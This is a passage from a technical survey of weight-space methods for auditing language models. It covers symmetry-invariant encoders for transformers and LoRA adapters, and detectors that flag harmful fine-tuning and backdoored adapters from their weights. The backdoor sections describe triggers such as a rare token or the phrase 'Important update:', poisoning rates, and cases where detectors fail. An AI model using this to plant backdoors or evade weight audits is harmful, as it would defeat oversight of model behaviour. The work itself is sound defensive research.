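Wolanowsky and colleagues acknowledge that they left out some symmetries. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) names the main ones. In a feed-forward layer with ReLU activation, each neuron can be rescaled as described earlier. Similarly, in the normalisation steps, one can multiply an entry's scale and shift by any nonzero number, including −1 (a sign flip), and divide the weights applied to that entry by the same number.

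For many current models the list is also too long. Their attention layers use rotary position encoding, which inserts a rotation $R$ between the query and key matrices, with an angle that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The product becomes $QRK^{\top}$, and $G$ cancels only if it commutes with $R$. In the 2×2 example, with a quarter turn for $R$, the original matrices give

$$QRK^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

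whereas the altered ones give

$$(QG)R(KG^{-\top})^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}7&-4\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that rotary position encodings reduce the query-key symmetries to rotations and rescalings of separate pairs of dimensions. For a head of width 128, this leaves 128 free parameters instead of 16,384. Rotary encodings don't affect the value-output symmetry. Older sinusoidal encodings, which add a fixed pattern to the input, change neither symmetry.

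Grouped-query attention, another common feature, makes several query heads share one key head and one value head. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), the heads in a group must also share their value-output transformation. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts the free parameters that remain in the query-key transformation when a model uses both features. With 64 query heads of width 128 in eight groups, the count falls from about a million per layer to 1,024.

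If an auditor augments a model organism that uses rotary encoding by inserting an arbitrary $G$ between the query and key matrices, the new model behaves differently, and the old label may be false for it. The encoder of Wolanowsky and colleagues would also need changes, because the forward pass they analyse has no rotary encoding. A version that reads only the product $QK^{\top}$ would give the two models in the example the same embedding, although they compute different functions.

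### A graph that ignores order

The encoder builds on the graph of neurons and weights in NVIDIA's *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (2024) and processes it with a graph neural network. In each round, every node updates its state from the average of its neighbours' states and the edges between them, so the order of the neurons does not affect the result.

A graph with only these edges would allow too many reorderings, because each layer of the residual stream could be reordered on its own. Wolanowsky and colleagues therefore add coupling edges, which carry no weight and join each entry of one residual layer to the same entry of the next. Any reordering that preserves these edges must be the same throughout the model. An extra node for each head groups that head's nodes, so that heads can be reordered only as whole units. Further coupling edges keep the vocabulary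 in the same order in the embedding and unembedding matrices.

The general-linear symmetry needs a different method, since no reordering of nodes can reproduce an arbitrary $G$. One version of the encoder, GMT-GL, puts the entries of the products $Q_hK_h^{\top}$ and $V_hO_h$ on the edges instead of the entries of the separate matrices, so $G$ cancels before the encoder receives its input. The other version, GMT-P, keeps the separate matrices and is invariant only to reorderings of a head's $k$ dimensions.

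Wolanowsky and colleagues prove that two models of the same architecture give the same graph, apart from node names, exactly when one of the version's symmetries relates them. (For GMT-GL, the attention matrices must have full rank.) The graph therefore loses only what the symmetries make irrelevant. The theorem doesn't extend to the graph neural network, which can still give two different graphs the same embedding. The network runs for only three rounds, so each node's state depends only on nodes at most three edges away. The encoder could detect a behaviour that depends on a combination of weights in distant blocks only through the averages and other summaries it takes over the whole graph at the end.

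Invariance to $G$ can make the graphs larger. Each product is a $d\times d$ matrix, while the two matrices it replaces have $2dk$ entries together. With $k=d/H$, GMT-GL has $H/2$ times as many attention edges as GMT-P, which is half as many for one head and twice as many for four heads, the most that any model in the experiments has. With 64 heads it would have 32 times as many. Even at four heads, the graphs were large enough that Wolanowsky and colleagues trained GMT-GL for at most 130 epochs on one task, compared with 400 for the other encoders. GMT-GL's edges also don't correspond to single weights, so it can't be used to identify which weights someone changed.

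### Three tasks on small transformers

For the first task, Wolanowsky and colleagues trained 4,000 character-level language models on Shakespeare, each with its own random seed and training settings. They fine-tuned a random half of them on Wikipedia with LoRA, changing a random selection of the 24 main weight matrices in each model, and merged the adapters into the weights. The encoder had to identify which models had been fine-tuned.

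The second task used 3,000 smaller models with 91,000 to 150,000 weights each. Each model was trained on its own mixture of Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia, and the encoder had to predict the proportions. The score is the KL divergence between the true and predicted mixtures, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. The third task was to predict, for each weight in the fine-tuned models from the first task, whether fine-tuning had changed it.

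The plain network takes all the weights as one long list. To augment its training data, Wolanowsky and colleagues drew a random symmetry from the full group, including the matrices $G$, for each training model in every epoch and applied it to the model's weights. Training lasted at most 400 epochs and stopped early if results on validation models didn't improve, so the network was trained on at most 400 versions of each model. DeepSets, another baseline, treats the weights as an unordered collection of numbers.

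| Encoder | Fine-tuned or not (AUC) | Corpus mixture (KL divergence) | Which weights changed (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.62 | 0.264 | 0.56 |
| Plain network, augmented | 0.59 | 0.272 | 0.78 |
| DeepSets | 0.58 | 0.268 | 0.55 |
| Earlier graph method | 0.94 | 0.170 | 0.97 |
| GMT-P | 0.95 | 0.124 | 0.99 |
| GMT-GL | 0.96 | 0.124 | not applicable |

On the first task, the first three encoders all had an accuracy of exactly 50%, and their other scores imply that they put every test model in the same class. Their AUCs show that they ranked the models slightly better than chance. GMT-GL classified 86% of the test models correctly.

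The drop in AUC from 0.62 to 0.59 with augmentation may be due to chance. Wolanowsky and colleagues trained each configuration only once on this task, and an AUC near 0.6 would have a standard error of about 0.02 if the test set had, for example, 800 models. The small lead of GMT-GL over GMT-P may also be due to chance.

### A baseline that learned nothing

The corpus-mixture scores don't show whether augmentation helps or harms, because none of the networks learned anything useful about the mixture. Wolanowsky and colleagues drew the mixtures uniformly from all possible proportions, so a predictor that ignores the weights and always predicts one third for each corpus has an expected divergence of $\ln 3-\tfrac56\approx0.265$. The plain network scored about the same, at 0.264, as did the augmented one at 0.272 and DeepSets at 0.268.

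The plain network had other disadvantages besides the symmetries. Its first layer alone has more than 600 million coefficients, fitted to at most a few thousand models, while the graph encoders have 240,000 to 350,000 parameters in total. The models also differ in architecture. In the second task, some have three blocks and others five, so the same position in the list of weights can hold a feed-forward weight from one model and an attention weight from another. Applying symmetries to the weights doesn't correct this mismatch. The gap between 0.59 and 0.96 is therefore the combined effect of invariance, a much smaller encoder and a graph that marks each weight's role.

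Invariance on its own is worth little if the encoder discards too much to get it. DeepSets gives the same output for every reordering of the weights, including all the reorderings that leave a model's function intact, but it also ignores which weight belongs where. It did no better than the plain network. (Wolanowsky and colleagues didn't test simple statistics for each layer, which did so well on small image classifiers. These would have been a stronger rival, and an auditor could compute them in seconds.)

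The comparison between the two versions of GMT is cleaner, since both use the same graph neural network. Making the encoder invariant to all invertible matrices instead of just reorderings made almost no difference. The divergence on corpus mixtures was 0.124 for both versions, and the AUC on fine-tuning detection rose by less than 0.01. For these tasks, an encoder doesn't seem to need invariance to the model's largest symmetry. An auditor with limited computer memory could reasonably choose GMT-P, the version invariant only to reorderings.

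### Results with fewer models

Wolanowsky and colleagues also varied the number of training models on the corpus-mixture task, and GMT outperformed the earlier graph method at every number. Part of its lead could have come from the embedding matrix, which the earlier method doesn't take as input. To test this, they removed the embedding and unembedding matrices from the input of every encoder. All the encoders got worse, but GMT still led, and the earlier method stopped improving as the number of training models grew.

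Both versions of GMT did much worse in another comparison that used only 500 models, which is still far more than the 30 labelled models an auditor might have. All 500 shared one architecture, because the encoder from *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* accepts only one. Both versions had a divergence of 0.204, which was 23% lower than that of always answering "one third each". With the full 3,000 models, their divergence had been 53% lower, even though those models were more varied.

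The rival encoder has the general-linear symmetry of attention built in, but it scored 0.294, worse than the constant answer's expected score. So a built-in symmetry doesn't guarantee that an encoder can learn from a few hundred models, because the rest of its design matters too.

### Why random copies may not be enough

Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, asked how many random copies are needed to get the full statistical benefit of augmentation. For a standard family of estimators, the answer is roughly

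$$\frac{r}{r_{\mathrm{inv}}}$$

copies of each example, where $r$ is the dimension of the space of rules that the estimator can choose from, and $r_{\mathrm{inv}}$ is the dimension of the invariant rules among them. The size of the symmetry group doesn't appear, so a vast group need not be a problem in itself.

The ratio can still be large. Suppose a detector takes as input one 64×64 weight matrix whose rows and columns can be reordered freely. A linear rule has 4,096 coefficients, but the only linear quantity that stays the same under every reordering is the sum of all the entries, so the ratio is about 4,000. That sum is unlikely to be very informative. A rule built from products of two entries can measure more interesting properties, such as the overall size of the matrix or how alike its rows are. It has about 8.4 million coefficients and only four invariant quantities, so the ratio is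 about 2.1 million. The plain network was trained on at most 400 versions of each model. Using fewer copies than the ratio still reduces the error, but most of the symmetry remains unlearned.

The theorem requires a finite or compact group, from which one can draw uniformly, and the group of invertible matrices is neither. Anyone who augments with random invertible matrices $G$ has to decide how far they may be from the identity matrix. If they stay close to it, the copies hardly differ from the original. If they vary widely, the copies have query and key matrices of magnitudes that ordinary training rarely produces, and may do the same kind of harm as the phase shifts did with image networks.

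Augmenting with random matrices $G$ can also obscure a useful signal. Fine-tuning changes the size of a query matrix, and because training doesn't apply an arbitrary $G$ to its results, that size may distinguish real fine-tuned models from real untouched ones. In augmented copies, the size depends mostly on the draw of $G$, so the detector learns to ignore it before learning to use the product $QK^{\top}$ instead, which GMT-GL has from the start.

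Invariance learned through augmentation may not hold outside the training population. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) notes that a network trained with augmentation can be expected to respect a symmetry only approximately, and only on data like its training data. In an experiment in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, networks trained with rotated images gave similar outputs for all rotations of familiar kinds of image, but their outputs varied much more across rotations of unfamiliar kinds. A suspect model with an unknown training history is an unfamiliar kind of input, but a built-in symmetry still holds for it, provided the encoder accepts its architecture.

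### The task where augmentation helped

Augmentation raised the plain network's AUC from 0.56 to 0.78 when the task was to find the changed weights, possibly because this task supplies far more labels. A LoRA update alters a whole matrix, so each fine-tuned model has 24 labels instead of one, and the 2,000 models have 48,000 in total. Random symmetries leave these labels valid because the weights they rearrange stay in the same kind of matrix. They may also have stopped the network from memorising individual models. If the extra labels explain the improvement, it doesn't help an auditor who has one disposition label per model.

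The augmented network was still far behind the graph methods, and it continued to mark nearly all weights as unchanged. The AUCs are safer to compare than the accuracies here, because Wolanowsky and colleagues probably tested the two groups of encoders on different mixes of weights. The plain network's scores imply that about 76% of the weights in its test were unchanged. If the graph methods had been tested on the same mix, their accuracy could not have equalled their average score over the two classes, but the two were equal (both were 0.952 for GMT-P).

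An auditor might find this kind of detector useful before training a disposition detector. If it can identify the changed matrices without access to the base model, the auditor can restrict the disposition detector's features to those matrices.

### Fine-tuning is not a disposition

The tasks that Wolanowsky and colleagues call small-scale proxies for auditing questions are still far from an actual audit. A detector that recognises fine-tuning would flag the benign controls along with the model organisms. Their detector may even have learned something narrower than fine-tuning in general, because all 2,000 adapters had rank 4 and the same scaling factor, and all of them adapted a model from Shakespeare to Wikipedia.

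Corpus mixtures are closer to what an auditor wants to know, because the labels describe a model's training data. But the mixtures differ widely, with Shakespeare supplying anywhere from almost none to nearly all of a model's text, whereas a hidden behaviour may come from a few thousand conversations added to a long and ordinary training history.

The experiments also don't show that the encoder works at a realistic size. The largest model has about 5 million weights. GMT-P needs an edge for every weight and stores 64 numbers per edge, so a model with 70 billion weights would take about 4.5 trillion numbers for the edges alone. Wolanowsky and colleagues expect much larger models to need specialised graph methods.

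Symmetry also matters as much as it can in this collection, because each of the 4,000 models started from its own random weights. The neurons of any two models are therefore in unrelated orders, and a detector that compares the models position by position compares unrelated numbers. The graph encoder's advantage would probably be much smaller for model organisms and controls that share a base model, and therefore a neuron order.

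## Adapters trained on one shared base model

Organisms and controls usually start as copies of one public language model, so their neurons start in the same order. An adapter could in principle swap two neurons, because a swap is a rank-one change to each weight matrix. But a swap leaves the model's answers unchanged, so the training loss doesn't favour it. Neuron order should therefore differ little between the models, which leaves little for reordered copies to correct.

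### What a common start is worth

Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, measured how much a shared starting point helps a detector. They trained two populations of 500 small image classifiers, each network on 25 classes drawn from the same 50. In one population each network started from its own random weights, while in the other they all started from a single network trained for one epoch on different classes. A linear classifier then predicted from each network's weights which classes it had learned. Its accuracy was 84.4% with the shared start and 50.2%, no better than guessing, without it.

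This experiment varies all the starting weights, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from neuron order. A direct test would randomly reorder the neurons in the networks that share starting weights and refit the classifier.

Adding networks from other starting points made the classifier worse. Accuracy fell from 84.4% with 350 networks from one starting point to 75.2% when 350 from a second were added, and to 72.4% with 1,400 networks from four. If a detector compares weights position by position, 30 model organisms trained from one base model may therefore be more useful than 60 split between two. A detector restricted to one family of models can still cover many models, because Horwitz and colleagues found that 20 families account for half of the roughly 250,000 public models whose ancestry they could establish.

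As further evidence, Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning on LoRAs* that simple methods can merge fine-tuned versions of one model without first matching their neurons. They add that an adapter generally has no neuron-reordering symmetry of its own, because the frozen base model's neurons stay in the same order.

The toy network from the start shows why. Suppose an adapter adds 6 to the second input weight of the first neuron. For the inputs 2 and 1, the output rises from 7 to 31. If the auditor reorders the adapter but not the base, the 6 is added to the second neuron instead, and the output is 1. The reordered copy is a different model, so the old label may be false for it. Reordering the base as well restores the output of 31, but the suspect models the auditor receives don't have their neurons in that order.

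Random reordering can also remove useful signal. Suppose organisms differ from controls at one known neuron out of 4,096, and every neuron's value has independent noise of the same size. A linear rule can read that neuron alone, but after random reordering it can use only the sum over all the neurons. The sum has 64 times as much noise, so detecting the same difference takes about 4,096 times as many models. These figures are calculated for the simplest detector, not measured. An encoder that also takes the base weights as input could use them to identify the neuron, and would lose much less signal.

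### One update, many pairs of matrices

A different symmetry remains. A LoRA adapter of rank $r$ stores its update to a weight matrix as a product $BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. For any invertible $r\times r$ matrix $G$,

$$BA=(BG)(G^{-1}A).$$

The cancellation is the same as in attention heads, but rotary position encoding doesn't disturb it, because the model uses only the product. With rank one, $G$ is a single number. For $G=2$,

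$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&6\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which is the update from the toy example. As plain lists, the two adapters are (2, 0, 0, 3) and (4, 0, 0, 1.5). They are 2.5 apart, although the first list has a length of only 3.6. With $G=-1$ the second list is the exact opposite of the first, and the model still behaves identically.

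At higher ranks, $G$ also mixes the columns of $B$. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096×4,096 matrix has 65,536 numbers, and the 64 entries of $G$ can change all of them. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that this makes an adapter's individual rank components arbitrary. Depending on $G$, deleting one column of $B$ and the matching row of $A$ can change the update slightly or by an arbitrarily large amount. An auditor who deletes components as an augmentation therefore shouldn't expect the effect to be equally mild for every adapter.

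Different training runs produce different pairs because of how they start. *RefLoRA* (2025) describes the usual choice, in which one matrix starts with small random numbers and the other with zeros, so that the adapter initially adds nothing. Let $A$ be the random one, with $n$ columns, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ leaves $A$ unchanged and gives $B=-\eta gA^{\top}$, so the update is

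$$BA=-\eta\,gA^{\top}A.$$

The product still contains the random matrix $A$. For two runs on identical data with independently drawn $A$, the expected cosine similarity of the updates after this step is roughly $r/(r+n+1)$, or 0.002 for rank 8 and $n=4{,}096$. Later steps also train $A$ and may bring the updates closer. But some of the variation between seeds is in the update itself, and a method that only removes $G$ doesn't remove that variation.

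### Random factorisations as training data

The auditor can multiply the labelled adapters by drawing random matrices $G$ and storing each organism as $(BG, G^{-1}A)$. The copies keep their labels.

However, a linear probe on the raw numbers learns nothing from them. Setting $G=-1$ gives every list $x$ a partner $-x$ with the same label. A probe with coefficients $w$ scores the two as $w\cdot x$ and $-w\cdot x$, so the evidence from one cancels the evidence from the other, and least squares sets every coefficient to zero. Only a nonlinear encoder can benefit, and it has to learn from examples to multiply entries of $B$ by entries of $A$. The auditor also has to decide how large the entries of $G$ may be, which was already a difficulty with attention.

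The two main studies of adapter encoders remove the ambiguity by design instead of training on random copies.

### Layers in which the matrix cancels

The encoder of Putterman and colleagues, GL-net, multiplies $B$ from the left by a learned matrix $\Phi$ and $A$ from the right by a learned matrix $\Psi$. Neither operation touches the side where $G$ acts, and they prove that no other linear layer handles $G$ correctly. Multiplying the results together then removes it:

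$$(\Phi BG)(G^{-1}A\Psi)=\Phi BA\Psi.$$

An ordinary network takes these small products, each about 32×32, as input. One layer of this kind was often enough, so GL-net is in practice a learned summary of each update followed by a plain classifier. For a 4,096×4,096 weight matrix, $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ together have about 262,000 coefficients, and 30 labels are too few to determine them without pretraining or a strong penalty.

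They tested GL-net and four simpler inputs on three collections. One has 3,900 adapters that each make an image generator draw a particular celebrity, and another has 2,046 adapters, each trained on a subset of ten object classes. The third has 2,000 adapters for Qwen2 1.5B, a small language model, each trained on science questions from a random subset of 19 exam sources. The first three columns give accuracy, and the last gives $R^2$ for predicting the language model's score on a science test.

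| Input to the classifier | Facial features | Object classes | Exam sources | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw $B$ and $A$ | 72.4% | 49.6% | 51.6% | 0.107 |
| $B$ and $A$ rotated towards a reference adapter | 87.2% | 87.8% | 55.0% | 0.965 |
| Singular values of $BA$ | 77.3% | 65.6% | 55.1% | 0.983 |
| All entries of $BA$ | 89.1% | 88.9% | 62.5% | 0.981 |
| GL-net | 91.3% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 0.987 |

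The classifier that used the multiplied-out matrices depends entirely on neuron order, yet it did nearly as well as GL-net. Putterman and colleagues also suggest, based on a separate task of predicting image quality, that neuron reordering matters less for adapters. This evidence is indirect because it comes from experiments that did not shuffle the neurons.

The singular values measure how strongly an update acts along its main directions, but not what those directions are. They are the same for an update and its negative, so they can't distinguish an adapter that adds flattery from one that subtracts it. They still predicted the test score almost perfectly, probably because the score depends mostly on how heavily each adapter was trained. They were also by far the best input for predicting how many images an adapter was trained on, with 73.1% accuracy compared with 46.8% for GL-net. If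 organisms and controls differ in the amount of training data, as they did in Kane and colleagues' experiment, a detector could use the same information as a shortcut.

Of these labels, the exam sources come closest to describing what a language model has learned, and the best accuracy on them was only 62.5%. Even that may overstate how much the classifier had learned, because someone who knew only how many of the 19 sources each run used would average 75% by guessing "all" when a run used more than half of them and "none" otherwise.

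### A canonical form for each update

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, replace each pair of matrices by a canonical form before any learning takes place. The natural candidate is the singular value decomposition, which writes the update as a sum of simple pieces,

$$BA=\sum_{k=1}^{r}\sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

Here the $u_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space, the $v_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the singular values $\sigma_k$, listed in decreasing order, measure the strength of each piece. The decomposition depends only on the product, so $G$ has no effect on it.

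Forming the full product would be slow, and W2T avoids it in three steps. It first factors $B=Q_BR_B$ and $A^{\top}=Q_AR_A$, where the columns of each $Q$ are perpendicular with length 1 and each $R$ is a small $r\times r$ matrix (the QR decomposition). It then decomposes the small matrix

$$M=R_BR_A^{\top}=\hat U\Sigma\hat V^{\top},$$

and finally recovers the directions as $U=Q_B\hat U$ and $V=Q_A\hat V$. For the rank-one example, the pair (2, 0) and (0, 3) gives $R_B=2$ and $R_A=3$, while the pair (4, 0) and (0, 1.5) gives 4 and 1.5. Both have $M=6$, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). In a timing test this route took 0.8 milliseconds, against 73 for decomposing the full product.

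Each piece becomes one token. Separate learned layers compress $u_k$ and $v_k$, another layer combines them, and a function of $\log(1+\sigma_k)$ rescales and shifts the result. A small transformer then processes the $r$ tokens of each weight matrix together, and W2T averages the resulting tokens, weighting each in proportion to its singular value. A second transformer combines the averages from all the weight matrices, each labelled with its layer and type, and a learned weighted average of its outputs gives the embedding.

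Weighting tokens by strength could hide a rare behaviour, as SANE's averaging could. If a matrix has two pieces with singular values 10 and 0.1, and a triggered behaviour depends on the weaker piece, that piece's token makes up only about 1% of the average. The first transformer can copy information from the weak token to the strong one before the averaging, but it would need training examples that reward doing so.

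An exact canonical form turns every copy of an organism into the same tokens, so random factorisations add no new training examples, with two exceptions. The first is that $u_k$ and $v_k$ can both change sign without changing the update, which gives a rank-8 adapter $2^8=256$ versions per weight matrix. W2T fixes the signs by a rule, but the rule might give opposite signs to two similar adapters, so an auditor could train on random sign choices instead. The second exception is tied singular values, whose directions can be rotated freely. When two singular values are merely close, a little more training can change their directions a lot.

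Han and colleagues checked the invariance by applying random matrices $G$ to trained adapters. The embeddings hardly changed and the predictions stayed stable. When they fed the raw matrices to the same encoder, the embeddings and predictions changed sharply, and accuracy on facial features fell close to that of the ordinary encoders.

### Faces, birds and emotions

The main experiments used large labelled collections, with 80% of each for training. The face collection has 10,177 adapters for an image generator, one per person, labelled with 40 facial attributes. The bird collection has 11,788 adapters, each trained on one photograph and labelled with 312 attributes. For language, Han and colleagues trained 20,000 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, each on one short text labelled with some of 28 emotions. The table gives the AUC.

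| Encoder | Faces | Birds | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network on raw $B$ and $A$ | 0.516 | 0.478 | 0.494 |
| GL-net | 0.895 | 0.698 | 0.478 |
| W2T | 0.896 | 0.737 | 0.613 |

Removing the ambiguity accounts for nearly all of the gain on faces, where the choice of method for removing it makes little difference. On emotions, GL-net did no better than chance, and W2T reached only 0.613 after training on about 16,000 labelled adapters.

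The emotion task may be harder than detecting an organism. Each adapter was trained on a single text for one to four passes, so training probably lasted only a few steps. If every run drew its own random starting matrix, the updates would still depend heavily on that draw, as in the one-step calculation, and W2T doesn't remove this dependence. An AuditBench organism is trained on thousands of conversations or documents, so it should carry a clearer trace of its training. But the trace of a hidden behaviour is mixed with that of everything else the model learned from those examples, whereas the emotional text was the adapter's entire training set.

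Han and colleagues also varied the number of training adapters, but they never used less than 70% of the data, which is about 5,700 labelled adapters even in the smallest collection with attribute labels. W2T improved faster than GL-net as labels were added over this range, but that is little evidence of how either method would perform with 30 labels. W2T's face encoder has 17.75 million parameters and is unlikely to learn from 30 examples without pretraining.

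An encoder trained on one base model's adapters did transfer to those of a closely related model. W2T learned the facial attributes from adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and scored 0.892 on adapters for version 1.5, compared with 0.893 for an encoder trained on version 1.5 adapters.

### An embedding borrowed from another task

An auditor could train an encoder on labels that are easy to collect, then reuse its embedding to predict a disposition. Han and colleagues tried something similar. They trained each encoder on 10,000 Llama-3.2-3B adapters, all fine-tuned on easy science questions, to predict an adapter's test accuracy. They then froze the encoder and used it to search a pool of 1,296 adapters, covering four tasks, for those trained on the same task as a query adapter.

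The score (NDCG@10) is 100 if the ten nearest adapters all belong to the right task, and correct adapters count more the higher they rank. Each task supplies about a quarter of the pool, so a random ranking scores about 25.

| Method | Harder science questions | Yes-or-no questions | School mathematics | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of raw weights | 39.9 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 24.4 | 35.7 |
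| GL-net | 77.8 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 81.4 | 44.0 |
| W2T | 99.1 | 50.8 | 25.0 | 88.0 | 65.7 |

W2T's average of 65.7 is good evidence that an embedding can carry information beyond its training labels. Transfer was almost perfect on harder science questions, which closely resemble the encoder's training task, but no better than a random ranking on mathematics, where the raw weights did better.

Searching with one adapter as the query is close to what an auditor would do with a single organism and a repository of unlabelled adapters. W2T's score rose with the number of examples used to train the query adapter, from 42.8 with one example to 72.0 with 256. (The reported 65.7 matches its score with 64 examples, so the comparison probably used those queries.) However, adapters for different tasks differ in the format, length and subject of their training text, and two organisms with the same disposition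 may share none of these.

### Compliance or refusal

Facial attributes describe the content of the training data, and test accuracy depends largely on the strength of training. A disposition detector has to recognise what a model learned to do, even when organisms and controls were trained on the same prompts. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of adapters on identical prompts in the same order, with the same seed and settings. On the harmful prompts, one adapter in each pair learned to comply and the other to refuse.

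Their detector, TRACE, needs only the inner products of updates, which it can compute without forming the full matrices:

$$\langle B_iA_i,\,B_jA_j\rangle=\mathrm{tr}\big(B_i^{\top}B_j\,A_jA_i^{\top}\big).$$

The choice of $G$ also cancels in TRACE, which compares a suspect adapter's update with the average updates of reference adapters trained on harmful compliance, refusal and ordinary tasks. It scores how much of the resemblance is to the harmful adapters. Across four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it separated complying from refusing adapters with an average AUC of 0.988, compared with 0.744 using only the size of the update.

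Four reference adapters of each kind did nearly as well as 16 on two of the base models, and the other two needed eight of each kind. That is a total of 12 to 24 labelled adapters per base model, with no pretraining or augmentation. The ridge regression described earlier also depends only on inner products, so an auditor with 30 labelled adapters could fit a probe to the full updates using a 30×30 table of those products. An encoder pretrained on thousands of adapters should beat that probe before anyone credits it with reducing the number of labels needed.

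TRACE also ranked fully fine-tuned models by their share of harmful training examples, using only LoRA adapters as references. The rank correlation with the true shares was at least 0.916 on all four base models. Yet on three of them, the direction from harmless to harmful updates in full fine-tuning was nearly perpendicular to the same direction in LoRA fine-tuning, with cosine similarities of 0.003 to 0.006. Updates can therefore be nearly perpendicular, as the one-step calculation predicts for different seeds, and still have enough in common for a detector to use.

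Willingness to answer harmful prompts is easy to detect, because a few such prompts would reveal it. Bao and colleagues also tested adapters that produced toxic text only after a secret trigger. TRACE scored 0.232 with the original reference adapters, far below chance, so it tended to rank the backdoored adapters as less harmful than clean ones. Adding 24 backdoored reference adapters for each base model raised the average to 0.721, but scores ranged from 0.563 on OLMo to 0.990 on Qwen.

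## Detectors built with few or no labelled harmful models

A detector made only for backdoors can use a much simpler input than TRACE does. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes each LoRA adapter by 20 numbers. The paper is a revised version of *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*.

### Twenty numbers per adapter

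The method starts from the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_r$ of an adapter's update $\Delta W=BA$, which measure the strengths of its rank-one components. As in W2T, it uses a QR decomposition to compute them without forming the full product. It then computes five statistics for each attention matrix.

| Statistic | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Leading singular value | $\sigma_1$ | Strength of the strongest piece |
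| Frobenius norm | $\sqrt{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$ | Overall size of the update |
| Energy concentration | $\sigma_1/\sum_j\sigma_j$ | Share of the strongest piece |
| Spectral entropy | $-\sum_j\pi_j\ln\pi_j$, with $\pi_j=\sigma_j/\sum_k\sigma_k$ | How evenly the pieces share the strength |
| Kurtosis | Fourth central moment of the entries of $\Delta W$, divided by their squared variance | Whether a few entries are far larger than the rest |

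An update with singular values (8, 1, 1) has a concentration of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64, while one with singular values (4, 3, 3) has a concentration of 0.4 and an entropy of 1.09. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoors to resemble the first update, because one strong component may be enough for a rule as simple as printing "HACKED" whenever the rare token "cf" appears. They computed the five statistics for the query, key, value and output matrices of a single layer and fitted a logistic regression to the resulting 20 numbers.

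Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B each had 600 adapters, split into a calibration set of 500 and a test set of 100. The calibration set had 400 benign adapters, 50 from each of eight datasets that included instructions, questions and code, and 100 poisoned ones. Half of the poisoned adapters responded to the rare token and half to the phrase "Important update:", and between 1% and 5% of their training examples were poisoned. The logistic regression was fitted on 80% of the calibration set, and the other 20% was used to set the threshold. The test set had 50 benign and 50 poisoned adapters, and the detector classified all 100 correctly for every base model.

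Under the earlier rule for plain least squares, 20 features need about 101 labels, and the researchers had 400. The raw matrices of one Llama adapter contain about 330,000 numbers, which would need 1.6 million labels under the same rule. By choosing which statistics to use, the researchers reduced the weights to a few features, which pretraining would otherwise have to do. But they had to repeat the labelling for each base model, because the most informative statistic was kurtosis for Llama, entropy for Gemma and concentration for Qwen. They didn't test how few labels would have been enough.

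The 20 numbers measure how strong and concentrated an update is, but give very little information about what it does. Like the singular values alone, they are the same for an update and its negative. Summary statistics can also miss harmful training. In a pilot experiment with seven adapters, Paul found that after 600 steps of harmful training, the average size and rank of the updates were within 4% of those of healthy adapters, although the model's behaviour had changed the most by then.

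### How similar the test adapters were

The test adapters had new random seeds but the same two triggers, poisoning rates, rank and layer as the calibration adapters. Their benign tasks came from four of the eight calibration datasets. The perfect score is therefore no evidence that the detector would recognise an unfamiliar attack. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured how separable the two classes were at several ranks and layers, but they did not test whether a detector fitted at one setting works at another.

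Based on that comparison, they chose layer 21, where a composite separability score was 0.79, compared with 0.07 at layer 9. The adapters in the main experiment changed only layer 21, so any backdoor had to be there, but an adapter from a public repository may change every layer.

The paper doesn't state which ordinary data the poisoned adapters were trained on, or with what settings, so it's harder to judge whether they were trained the same way as the benign ones. If the poisoned adapters all came from one instruction dataset, for example, the detector could have learned to recognise that dataset. The test set is also small, so even with no false alarms among 50 benign adapters, the true false-alarm rate for each base model could still be almost 6%.

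### The same recipe with and without a backdoor

In one experiment, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used the same dataset and settings to train clean and poisoned adapters for Qwen2.5 1.5B. All the adapters learned to classify prompts as attacks or harmless requests. The poisoned ones were also trained on 15 to 24 altered examples, which taught them to classify any attack containing a certain phrase as harmless.

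The experiment compared 19 statistics computed over all 196 matrices that each adapter changes. One of them, the spread in update size across matrices, perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones. Four clean adapters is a very small sample, but a random ranking would put all four at the bottom only once in 46,376 tries, so luck is unlikely to explain the result, even after trying 19 statistics.

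Measures of spectral concentration had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64, which doesn't fit well with the idea that backdoors concentrate an update in one strong component. Perhaps a backdoor has to be concentrated when it is confined to one layer but not when it is spread over 28.

On the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model, the AUC of the statistic that had performed best fell from 1.00 to about 0.64, and none of the other 18 exceeded 0.70. The backdoors worked better on this larger model, where 15 poisoned examples made the trigger succeed 96% of the time, compared with 31% on the smaller one.

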